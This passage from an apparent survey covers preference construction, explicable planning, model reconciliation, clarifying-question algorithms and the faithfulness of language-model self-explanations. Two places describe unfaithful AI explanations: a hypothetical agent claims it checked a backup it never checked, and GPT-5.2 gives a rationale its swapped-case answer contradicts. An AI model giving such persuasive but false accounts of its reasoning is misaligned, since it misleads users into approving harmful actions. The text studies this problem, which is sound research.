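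Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, designed a system for users whose standards develop as they work. It generates awkward cases for a written policy, asks the user to explain what the model got wrong, and keeps the cases as tests for the next version. Sixteen university students in South Korea wrote rules for moderating online comments, once with this system and once with a plain editor, spending up to ten minutes on each. After each round, they labelled 20 new comments by hand. A model following their rules agreed with these labels more closely when they had written the rules with the system (an average F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the editor (0.56). They wrote about three rules either way, but nine of the 16 students included concrete examples when using the system, compared with two when using the editor.

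Some participants said that seeing realistic borderline comments had helped them set more detailed standards. But they labelled the comments only after writing the rules, so the scores measure how well the rules captured their final standards and can't show whether those standards had changed. The system also suggested wording, which the plain editor did not, so better drafting may explain part of the improvement.

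### Whether preferences exist before anyone asks

Psychologists had been debating this for decades before anyone graded a language model's outputs. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that the evidence mostly supports the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already had.

Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% named a higher price for the long shot, including 87% of those who had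 just chosen the safer bet.

The two methods revealed different rankings, which suggests that people don't simply look up a ranking in their heads. Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when naming a price and to the chances of winning when choosing. Later experiments supported this. The share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of cash.

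Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) ask in their book *The Construction of Preference* whether people sometimes construct preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. An agent's first draft and the form of its questions are both such cues. The office worker might favour one archive layout if the agent asks her to choose between two, and the other if it asks how long she would wait for each.

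There is also good reason to think some preferences are stable. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the choice repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Perhaps those people had a settled ranking all along and needed practice in expressing it, though the penalties may just have taught them to be consistent. The casino bets were also very closely matched, whereas the office worker is unlikely to change her mind about losing the lease because someone has rephrased the question.

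A stable preference can be hard to state until something violates it. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people who used language models in research to keep diaries of responses that didn't fit the situation, then discussed the diaries with them in workshops. Participants mostly experienced these moments as surprises or as breakdowns in a task, and afterwards identified values that were at risk, such as research integrity. They presumably cared about integrity before these incidents. But the workshops asked them to name values, which may have encouraged them to find a principle behind an ordinary annoyance.

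### Reflecting before settling on an objective

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) introduce Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a system for people whose preferences are still forming. The user names a value, such as respectfulness, and the system learns what she means by it in two loops.

In the *preference construction loop*, the system sorts recordings of an agent's behaviour into clusters and shows a user the most typical recording from each. She says whether the behaviour in each one is respectful, and why. A language model then lists features she may be relying on and suggests others she could consider, and she explains whether the suggested features matter to her. If this changes her view, she starts the loop again.

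Once she confirms that her view is stable, the *uncertainty reduction loop* begins. The language model reads the whole conversation and estimates the probability $p(1\mid\tau)$ that a recording $\tau$ counts as respectful by her standards, and the probability $p(0\mid\tau)$ that it does not. Its uncertainty is

$$U(\tau)=1-\big|\,p(1\mid\tau)-p(0\mid\tau)\,\big|.$$

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The system asks her about the recording with the highest uncertainty, adds her explanation to the conversation, and repeats this until the highest uncertainty falls below a threshold. From then on, the language model serves as her reward function, giving 1 to behaviour it classifies as respectful and 0 to the rest.

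Blair and colleagues tested IRDA on 21 people who judged whether an apple-picking agent treated its neighbours respectfully, and on nine who decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk. They compared it with a version that collected explanations of examples without the reflective dialogue. In the apple study, IRDA predicted people's later judgements with 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 59% for the other version (guessing would give 50%). In the car study, the accuracies were 65% and 53% (p = 0.05). Small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79% in the car study, but IRDA used only six examples, so the dialogue is most useful when labels are scarce. The system ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and a current model might do much better with or without the dialogue.

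The dialogue may have helped people form preferences, or only describe ones they already had. In interviews, several participants in the apple study said that their idea of respect had broadened, in some cases because the system had suggested a feature they hadn't considered. Others kept their original view. Only seven of the 21 people in the apple study and one of the nine in the car study repeated the construction loop, and the researchers allowed only one repeat. Participants labelled their test cases only after the dialogue, so the higher accuracy could mean that their views became clearer, or just that the model had more text about views they already held. Labelling the same cases before and after the dialogue would help to separate these explanations. It could also show whether the system's suggestions were moving people towards particular views, a risk that formal models of changing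 rewards are meant to capture.

### How requests develop over many turns

Work from 2026 has begun to treat the user's intent as something that changes during a conversation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, distinguish a user who knows what she wants but hasn't said it from one who has a leaning she can't yet put into words. They model the second user with a set $I_t$ of requirements she can state at turn $t$, and a set $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ of more specific ones she would recognise if she saw them. After the AI system responds, her requirements become

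$$I_{t+1}=I_t\cup E_t,$$

where $E_t$ contains those members of $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ that the response shows her or asks about directly. Someone who wants a poem about an animal might read one about a dog and realise that she wants the animal to be a pet. Asking her "what kind of animal?" would not have helped, because she had no answer yet.

In this model, requirements only accumulate. To check that assumption, Kim and colleagues examined conversations in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with a language model, and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. This fits the idea that people have stable leanings and gradually uncover them. But someone who had no leaning and accepted the model's first suggestion wouldn't reverse anything either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that it would give the AI system more influence over what people end up wanting.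 Showing similar people different options would be a better test. A user with a hidden leaning towards cats should keep turning down dogs, while a user without one might accept whichever animal was offered first.

The same people rated models trained in different ways. Of those who used the model trained to help people discover what they want, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference is one person.

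An agent also has to act on a changed request, whatever caused the change. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested this by writing conversations that lead up to problems with known answers. A simulated user reveals details late, revises earlier details, or switches to a related task, but always ends by asking for the original problem. After two changes of each type, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 65% to 57% on difficult search questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% on software tasks. Three other models scored zero on those tasks, at least one because it used up its allowance of tool calls.

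These simulated users followed a script that changed their requests regardless of what the agent showed them, so the study measures how well agents keep up with changes, but not why people make them. In one example, a user asks for a restaurant in New York, then changes this to Brooklyn. An agent that keeps up will search in Brooklyn, but if it finds nothing suitable there, whether it should try the rest of the city depends on why the user changed her mind.

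## Acting as the user expects, or explaining the difference

Even when the request stays the same, an agent's best way of carrying it out may differ from what the user expects. An agent that anticipates this has two basic remedies. It can do what the user expects, even if that means following a somewhat worse plan, or it can do what it thinks best and correct the user's beliefs that make its plan look odd. Zahedi and colleagues call these *model-following* and *model-communication* behaviour. Both rely on the agent's estimate of the user's model.

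### Acting as the user expects

Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building while its commander is outside with an old map. She thinks the short route to the far room takes 5 units of time and the long route 8. The robot has found debris that would slow it down on the short route, so it estimates 12 for that route and 8 for the long one. The robot's best plan is therefore the long route, but the commander expects it to take the short one.

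*Explicable* behaviour is close to what the user's model of the agent predicts. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues base a plan's *explicability score* on its distance from the nearest plan the user expects. In its simplest form the score is

$$E(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R_h)=-\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_h}\mathcal{D}(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $\Pi_h$ is the set of plans she expects and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between two plans. If distance means the difference in cost as the commander sees it, the short route scores 0 and the long route −3. An agent that wants to be explicable picks the highest-scoring plan that works in its own model.

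Cost is only one way to measure the distance between a plan and what people expect, and two plans with the same cost can look very different. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) combines several distance measures and uses people's feedback to learn how much each one matters. In its user studies, with a simulated car and a delivery robot, plans chosen this way scored higher for explicability than optimal plans. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) instead scores plans from 0 to 1 using the task labels that people attach to each action. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, point out that the labelling approach has a weakness, because people can see what an action is for without having expected it. For example, the commander could label every step of the long route "going to the far room" and still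 wonder why the robot went that way.

Doing what the user expects can also leave the user with a false belief. If the robot crawls through the debris without mentioning it, the commander may send a rescue team down the same corridor.

### The smallest explanation that makes a plan look best

The other remedy is *model reconciliation*, in which the agent explains a plan by correcting the parts of the user's model that make the plan look wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) breaks each model into facts about the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections, each of which adds a fact from the agent's model to the user's or removes a fact that the agent's model doesn't contain.

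An explanation is *complete* if the agent's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in the user's corrected model. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest one that achieves this:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{MCE}}=\arg\min_{\mathcal{E}}|\mathcal{E}|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal{M}})=C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}},\qquad \widehat{\mathcal{M}}=\mathcal{M}^R_h+\mathcal{E}.$$

Here $C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal{M}})$ is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$ is the cost of the best plan in that model. The plan has to look optimal because people who ask "why this plan?" usually mean "why this plan and not another?" Proving only that the long route leads to the far room wouldn't tell the commander why it was chosen over other routes.

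Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the idea with Fetch, a robot that may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. The user's model lacks both requirements for driving and the fact that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

The search for an explanation starts from the user's uncorrected model. The best plan there has three actions, because it leaves out the tucking, so Fetch's four-action plan looks wasteful. The search then tries each correction alone and works out the best plan again:

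- If the user learns only that tucking lowers the torso, the three-action plan still seems to work.
- If she learns only that driving requires a lowered torso, Fetch's plan seems to fail, because she thinks the torso is still up.
- If she learns only that driving requires a tucked arm, no plan is shorter than Fetch's, so the search stops.

The search tries all corrections individually, then all pairs, then all sets of three, so the first explanation it finds is always as small as possible. To save time, it starts with corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the user would otherwise prefer.

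Even so, the search is slow, because each candidate model is a new planning problem and ten differences allow 1,024 candidates. On one block-stacking problem, the search time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten. The explanations were often short, with one to three corrections out of ten being enough in two of the three test domains, but the third needed four or five out of five.

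The smallest explanation may not stay complete. If Fetch's user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because she still thinks that tucking leaves the torso up. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if it stays complete whichever other differences the user later learns about. The smallest monotonic explanation here is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Several explanations can also tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users don't value them equally.

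The method as described assumes that the agent knows the user's model. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues relax this assumption by listing $k$ facts that the user may or may not believe, which gives $2^k$ possible models. The agent needs to check only two. If its plan is optimal in the model where the goal is easiest to reach, and still works in the model where it is hardest, it is optimal in all of them, because a harder model never allows a better plan than the easiest one does. The agent can also ask what the user knows before explaining. If the commander already knows that a path has collapsed, the robot may not need to explain anything. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that giving people only the facts that justify a plan could count as lying by omission.

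A complete explanation doesn't show that the user wants the plan. The agent with the full shared drive could fully explain to the office worker why deleting beats archiving, and she would still object. Model reconciliation corrects her beliefs about the agent, but her specification would still need repair.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 1 for telling the commander about the debris, and a penalty of $w$ for each unit by which its plan looks worse to her than the best plan she can see. Without an explanation, the long route looks 3 units worse than the short one.

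| Choice | Cost of the route | Cost of explaining | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, as expected | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Long route in silence | 8 | 0 | $3w$ | $8+3w$ |
| Long route, explained | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Explaining is better than staying silent when $8+3w>9$, or when $w$ is above one third. Taking the expected route is never the best choice with these values, but it would be if the penalty for explaining were above 4, perhaps because of a poor radio link, and $w$ were above four thirds.

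It is hard to choose a value for $w$ because the commander might do nothing about a surprising route, or she might stop the robot halfway. The calculation also leaves out the explanation's benefit on later trips, when she will already know about the debris. Models of repeated interaction can include this benefit.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, proposed a version of this trade-off that doesn't allow silence. The plan has to be optimal in the user's model after any explanation, and the agent minimises

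$$|\mathcal{E}|+\alpha\,\big(C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R)-C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}\big),$$

the number of corrections plus a weighted charge for the agent's extra effort. The short route takes 4 more units of effort than the robot's best plan, so it scores $4\alpha$. The long route with one correction scores 1. The robot should therefore explain whenever $\alpha$ is above a quarter.

Chakraborti and colleagues also measured the trade-off in a simulated rescue task. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that already looked optimal to the user needed no explanation but cost 16, almost three times as much as the best plans. These figures leave out the effort of understanding an explanation, which the researchers agree should count too.

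### Explanations as part of the plan

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats an explanation as one more action the agent can take. For each fact $p$, the planner tracks whether $p$ is true in the agent's model and whether the user believes $p$, written $\mathcal{B}(p)$. For example, a robot moving down a corridor changes both its position and its commander's belief about that position. Telling her that the corridor is clear changes only her beliefs. The robot may take an action only if it is possible in the robot's model and the commander believes it is possible.

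With the problem in this form, an ordinary planner can choose the route and the explanations together. In the worst case, finding a plan that works in both models is no harder than ordinary planning. Ensuring that the plan also looks optimal to the user takes an extra check. This approach solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, while a search through possible models solved 22.

It also lets the agent inform the user through ordinary actions. In one example, a rescue robot tries to minimise points, with most moves adding 10 and going through a door adding 20. When a message adds 1 point, the robot takes the route with the fewest points and sends two messages to tell the commander that the passage it will use is clear and that the one she would have chosen is blocked. When a message adds 100 points, the robot goes through a door that she believes is locked. Seeing the door open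 shows her that it was unlocked, so the robot sends only one message, about the blocked passage. When Sreedharan and colleagues replaced the requirement to look optimal with a penalty, the robot took the same route and sent no messages, which is in effect the silent option in the table.

The office worker's agent could likewise show her that the archive has room by moving a folder there while she watched. But an action is a poor explanation if the user can't undo it. If the agent deleted a shared folder, she would learn too late that it deletes shared folders. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that any explanation of an action should come before the agent first takes it, which would avoid this problem.

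The planner also assumes that the agent knows exactly what the user believes and that the user accepts every message. Real users may not accept what they are told. In the face-judging experiment described earlier, participants who had repeatedly seen figures on the AI's accuracy still underestimated it.

### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Researchers also describe behaviour as *legible* or *predictable*, and an agent can have one of these qualities without the others. Explicable behaviour fits what the user expects, given a goal she knows. Legible behaviour helps her work out which goal the agent is pursuing, and predictable behaviour helps her work out what the agent will do next. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan as more legible when it leaves fewer possible goals or models open, and more predictable when it leaves fewer ways to finish.

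Suppose the robot has to go two squares right and two squares up. Its six shortest routes are all equally explicable, but some are more predictable than others. If it starts by going right and then up, two shortest routes remain. If it starts by going right twice, only one remains, so the commander can predict the rest.

Chakraborti and colleagues' comparison of these terms also describes a robot that detours because its outstretched arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, but once the robot has started on it, she may be able to predict every remaining step.

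If the office worker doesn't know whether her agent means to archive the old folders or delete them, the agent could make its goal legible by creating a new archive folder first. Legibility is most useful while the agent is still working, since the result usually reveals the goal anyway, and once the folders were deleted it would be too late for her to object.

### How people respond to explained plans

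In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used human participants to test the method from their 2017 paper of the same name. They first asked 22 people to play the robot and justify 12 plans by correcting a teammate's out-of-date map. Twelve participants weren't told to be brief, and they mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as they thought necessary, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can give minimally complete explanations, but they seem to do so only when asked to be brief.

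Another 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a planned route and judged whether the route was optimal. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. But whenever the explanation was complete, the correct answer was "optimal", so participants could also have done well by simply trusting explained plans. Some explanations covered only the actions in the plan and couldn't prove that it was optimal. Participants generally judged those plans correctly too, which suggests they paid some attention to the content.

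People asked for explanations less often when a plan already looked optimal on their own map, but they still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. That difficulty matters because the theory assumes that users can find the best plan themselves. The exact rates may be unreliable, because the paper's counts for the different kinds of plan add up to 447, while 27 people with 12 maps each make 324 cases. The plan costs in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* come from the same study, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

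### Whether a language model's explanations help people predict it

The explanations in these studies were true by construction, because the program could only move the user's model towards the agent's. Language models explain themselves in ordinary prose, and nothing guarantees that this prose matches how they chose their actions. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test of this is *simulatability*, which measures how well an observer can predict what the model will do in a similar case.

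Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions and calculated

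$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}},$$

the *normalized simulatability gain*, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. They helped most on questions about diabetes (43% on average) and least on moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be fully predictable. For two models that the researchers tested repeatedly, knowing their usual answers perfectly would have produced gains of 78% and 91%, compared with actual gains of about 35%.

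Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but the substitutes still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit apparently came from reading a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model could supply without access to the first model's workings.

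In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would avoid intervening when equal numbers were at risk. With the men and women swapped, it made the car swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again.

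All the predictors in that study were language models, and people may get less from the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people an answer from GPT-4, a much older model, and asked them to predict how it would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although seeing each question a second time may account for some of that.

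Explanations helped Hong and Roth's language-model judges far more, raising a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to predict, so part of the gain may come from their declining less often. On the questions that people also answered, the language-model judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Language models are therefore a doubtful substitute for people in such tests, which limits what the larger study shows about users.

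Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped them predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question when it stated a rule that the model also applied there. They had trouble when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes they abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that didn't affect the model's answer. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

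An explanation like that can leave a user worse off than no explanation. Suppose the office worker's agent says it proposed deleting the old folders because the nightly backup keeps a copy of everything. The backup does exist, but the agent never checked it and chose deletion only because it was quicker. The plan no longer looks strange to her, and she now expects the agent to check for a backup before it deletes anything. On a drive with no backup, she may approve a deletion that she would have questioned before.

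She can't rule this out by asking the agent whether it always checks, because its answer would be another explanation of the same kind. She would learn more from the comparison that Mayne and colleagues make. She could give the agent the same request on a test drive that has no backup and see whether it still proposes to delete the folders.

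## Asking questions to recover the outcome the user had in mind

An explanation corrects what the user believes about the agent. An agent can also ask questions to find out what the user wanted, but it has to ask the right ones. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, the quickest way for a robot to make tea is to use some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. But the user's plan involves a ladder, which suggests that she wants the good leaves, and the robot can't climb it.

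Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't help, because the beliefs that left a gap in her request would also lead her to say yes. "Would you mind if I used the poorer leaves?" is much easier to answer. But the robot could ask any number of specific questions, so it needs a way to choose among them.

### What an impossible plan reveals

The robot starts by simulating the user's plan in her model. Let $\mathcal{D}^H$ be the actions she thinks the robot has, $I^H$ the starting situation as she imagines it, and $\pi^H$ her plan. If $\mathcal{T}$ gives the result of carrying out a plan, the state she expects at the end is

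$$S^H=\mathcal{T}(\pi^H,I^H,\mathcal{D}^H).$$

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that this state would satisfy her. If $G^H$ is the goal she stated and $G^*$ is everything she wants, then

$$G^H\subseteq G^*\subseteq S^H.$$

The user wants at least tea, and at most tea, good leaves, a ladder beside the cupboard and a robot that has climbed it. If the robot could bring about everything in $S^H$, it would satisfy her without asking anything. Here it can do everything except climb the ladder, so it only needs to ask whether she cares about that. If she doesn't, the robot can do all the rest, and if she does, no plan will work.

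To choose its questions, the algorithm estimates how likely each fact $f$ in $S^H$ is to be part of the goal:

$$P(f\in G^*)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\big|C(\pi^H)-C(\pi^*_f)\big|\big).$$

$C(\pi^H)$ is the cost of her plan, and $C(\pi^*_f)$ is the cost of the best plan, in her model, for the stated goal plus $f$. A higher $\beta$ means she plans more carefully. Fetching a ladder is a waste of effort if any tea will do, but it makes sense if she wants the good leaves, so using the good leaves gets a high probability. Wanting the robot to use the ladder would explain the effort equally well, so the robot still has to ask. The algorithm favours questions that are likely to settle whether a suitable plan exists. It stops when the robot can't achieve everything she has confirmed, or when one plan would achieve the stated goal, everything she has confirmed and everything the robot hasn't asked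 about.

In ten runs of the tea example, the algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average, so it can't always have asked about the ladder first. Its final plan may also look odd, because it aims for every fact the user hasn't ruled out. A robot that can carry a ladder but not climb one might put the ladder beside the cupboard and leave it there.

The wording of the question matters too. "Do you need me to use the ladder?" could get a yes from a user who thinks there is no other way to reach the good leaves, and the robot would wrongly conclude that the task was impossible. "Would you mind if I got the good leaves without the ladder?" avoids this because it also corrects her belief. The formal method assumes that her answers reflect only what she wants.

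Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from five standard planning domains, with a program answering for the user. In 13 problems, the robot could achieve the whole expected state and asked nothing. In the other 12, the algorithm often avoided few questions. It asked about 84% to 95% of the facts it could have asked about in the block-stacking problems, and it asked 29 questions on average in one rover problem. The method is therefore most useful when the robot can reproduce everything the user expected, because otherwise she may have to answer many questions.

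### Finding questions in a reward function

Expectation Alignment applies the same idea to a user who provides a reward function instead of a plan. In the version that Mechergui and Sreedharan turned into an algorithm, she expects the agent never to visit forbidden states and to visit goal states with a frequency above 0. The agent knows her domain and assumes, as before, that every policy optimal for her reward in that domain meets her expectations.

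A state that some optimal policy visits can't be forbidden, and one that some optimal policy misses can't be a goal, which leaves two lists:

- The *candidate forbidden states*, $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}^F$, are those that no optimal policy visits in her domain.
- The *candidate goal states*, $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}^G$, are those that every optimal policy visits there.

The first list includes states she believes are impossible. The office worker, for example, wrote her reward for free space thinking that archiving was the only way to get it. She doesn't know the agent can delete a folder, so a state in which the folder is permanently deleted is a candidate forbidden state. The state in which the folder is in the archive and the drive has space is a candidate goal state. If the archive has room, the agent can satisfy both lists by archiving the folder, without asking her anything.

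The agent finds these lists with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. The variables are the occupancy frequencies $x(s,a)$. They can't be negative, and for every state $s$ they must satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\delta(s,s_0)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s),$$

where $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other. This means that the visits to a state must equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. One program finds the highest total reward possible in the user's domain. To test whether a state belongs on the forbidden list, a second program holds the reward at that level and makes visits to the state as frequent as it can. If the best it can manage is zero, the state goes on the list. A third program holds the reward at the same level but bans visits to the state. If it has no solution,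 every optimal policy goes there, and the state is a candidate goal.

The agent then switches to its own transition probabilities and looks for a policy that satisfies both lists. As this may be impossible, each requirement becomes a soft constraint with a variable $d\geq 0$ that measures how badly the policy breaks it. The agent minimises the sum of these variables subject to

$$\sum_a x(s_i,a)-d_i=0\;\;\text{for } s_i\in\widehat{\mathcal{S}}^F,\qquad \sum_a x(s_j,a)+d_j\geq\varepsilon\;\;\text{for } s_j\in\widehat{\mathcal{S}}^G.$$

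If every $d$ is zero, the agent has its policy. Otherwise, it picks a state whose $d$ is positive and asks the user "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" It makes the requirement firm if the user says yes and drops it otherwise. The agent then solves the program again, and repeats this until it finds a policy that breaks no requirements, the firm requirements can't all be met together, or it runs out of candidates. Each answer removes a candidate, so the process always ends.

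The published program has 0 in place of $\varepsilon$, which can't be what Mechergui and Sreedharan intended. The frequencies and the $d$ variables are never negative, so their sum is always at least 0 and the constraint does nothing. The agent would never ask about a goal state, and it could count standing still as a success. The threshold has to be positive but small enough not to exclude policies that work. If a policy that picks one action per state can reach a given state at all, it can do so in at most $|S|-1$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states. A safe choice is therefore

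$$\varepsilon=(\gamma\,p_{\min})^{|S|-1},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest transition probability above 0 in the agent's domain. On an 11-by-11 grid with no randomness and $\gamma$ at 0.9, this is about 0.000003. The same correction applies to goals that the user has confirmed. So low a threshold also accepts a randomised policy that hardly ever reaches the goal, while a higher one might reject a reliable policy that takes a long time.

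The algorithm also treats each goal as a single state, although the framework allows sets of states. If the archive is full, the agent asks the office worker whether the folder needs to end up there. She may say no, because she only wants free space. Once the algorithm removes the archive states from the list, no remaining goal requires it to act, and it can leave the drive as it is.

### Tests on grid worlds

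Mechergui and Sreedharan tried the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, each at four sizes. The simulated user was wrong about something in each world, such as where the obstacles were or whether the robot could use a movable walkway. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 in a small four-room building to 14.25 in the largest walkway world, which had 121 squares.

The baseline for comparison was a modified form of inverse reward design that asks no questions. It gave every candidate goal state a high reward and every candidate forbidden state a negative one, then planned as usual. Its policies broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The table shows results for the largest grid of each kind.

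| World | Grid | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations broken by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 by 11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 by 11 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 12 by 12 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | 11 by 11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 by 9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

The baseline leaves out the distinctive step of inverse reward design, which is estimating how probable each possible true reward is. The comparison therefore shows that guessing from the lists is worse than asking about them, but it gives little evidence about inverse reward design itself. Minimax-regret querying, a rival method that does ask questions, solved none of the problems in 30 minutes. It spent that time working through an exponential number of policies, and it may do better when fewer features of the world are uncertain. The new algorithm took less than four minutes on average even on the slowest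 grids.

The algorithm broke no expectations, as its assumptions guarantee. A program that knew the correct answer replied truthfully to every question, and the agent knew exactly what the user believed. Mechergui and Sreedharan also don't report how often the algorithm found a policy and how often it concluded that none existed. A real user would also have to understand the questions. "Do I need to avoid this square?" is clear, but a state of the office drive is a complete arrangement of its files, which nobody could judge without help.

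### When the agent is unsure what the user believes

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent knows the user's model. In its example, a tourist asks a guide for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the centre on the way. He wants to see both but doesn't mention them, since he thinks any route will include them. The guide plans a trip by metro, so the tourist would see neither.

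In his model, the river crossing is a *bottleneck state*, meaning that every path to the goal passes through it. Tulli and colleagues assume that all his unstated goals are bottlenecks. They give the agent a set of models he might hold and treat every bottleneck in those models as a possible goal. The set can be infinite, because whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible. Models that differ only in their probabilities have the same bottlenecks, so a finite number of cases covers them all.

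The agent then works out which combinations of bottlenecks it can include in one policy. It models the questioning as an MDP in which each question has a cost and the user is equally likely to answer yes or no. Tulli and colleagues prove that the agent should first ask about any bottleneck it can't reach at all. A yes ends the search immediately, and the agent will usually have to resolve that question anyway. In the tea example, the agent would ask about the ladder first.

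The rule depends on yes and no being equally likely. Suppose a footbridge is closed, and the guide can include the market or the cathedral but not both. If the tourist has a 50% chance of wanting each of the three, asking about the footbridge first takes 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2.25 for starting with the market. But if the chance is 90% for the market, 90% for the cathedral and 10% for the footbridge, starting with the footbridge takes 2.71 questions on average and starting with the market takes 2.09. This is because his answers about the market and the cathedral will probably be enough to show that the guide can't give him everything he wants.

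In simulated grid worlds, this strategy took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on 4-by-4 grids, while asking about every bottleneck took 3.7 to 4.8. On 8-by-8 grids, it took 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6, in three of the four worlds. The fourth had so few bottlenecks that the strategy saved no questions. Each setting had only three runs, preparation for the 8-by-8 grids took more than five minutes, and no people took part.

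Asking about bottlenecks also misses some of what people take for granted. The tourist may want to travel above ground and see the city. Every route he can imagine would let him do that, but if those routes have no place in common, the agent has no bottleneck to ask about.

### When language models ask

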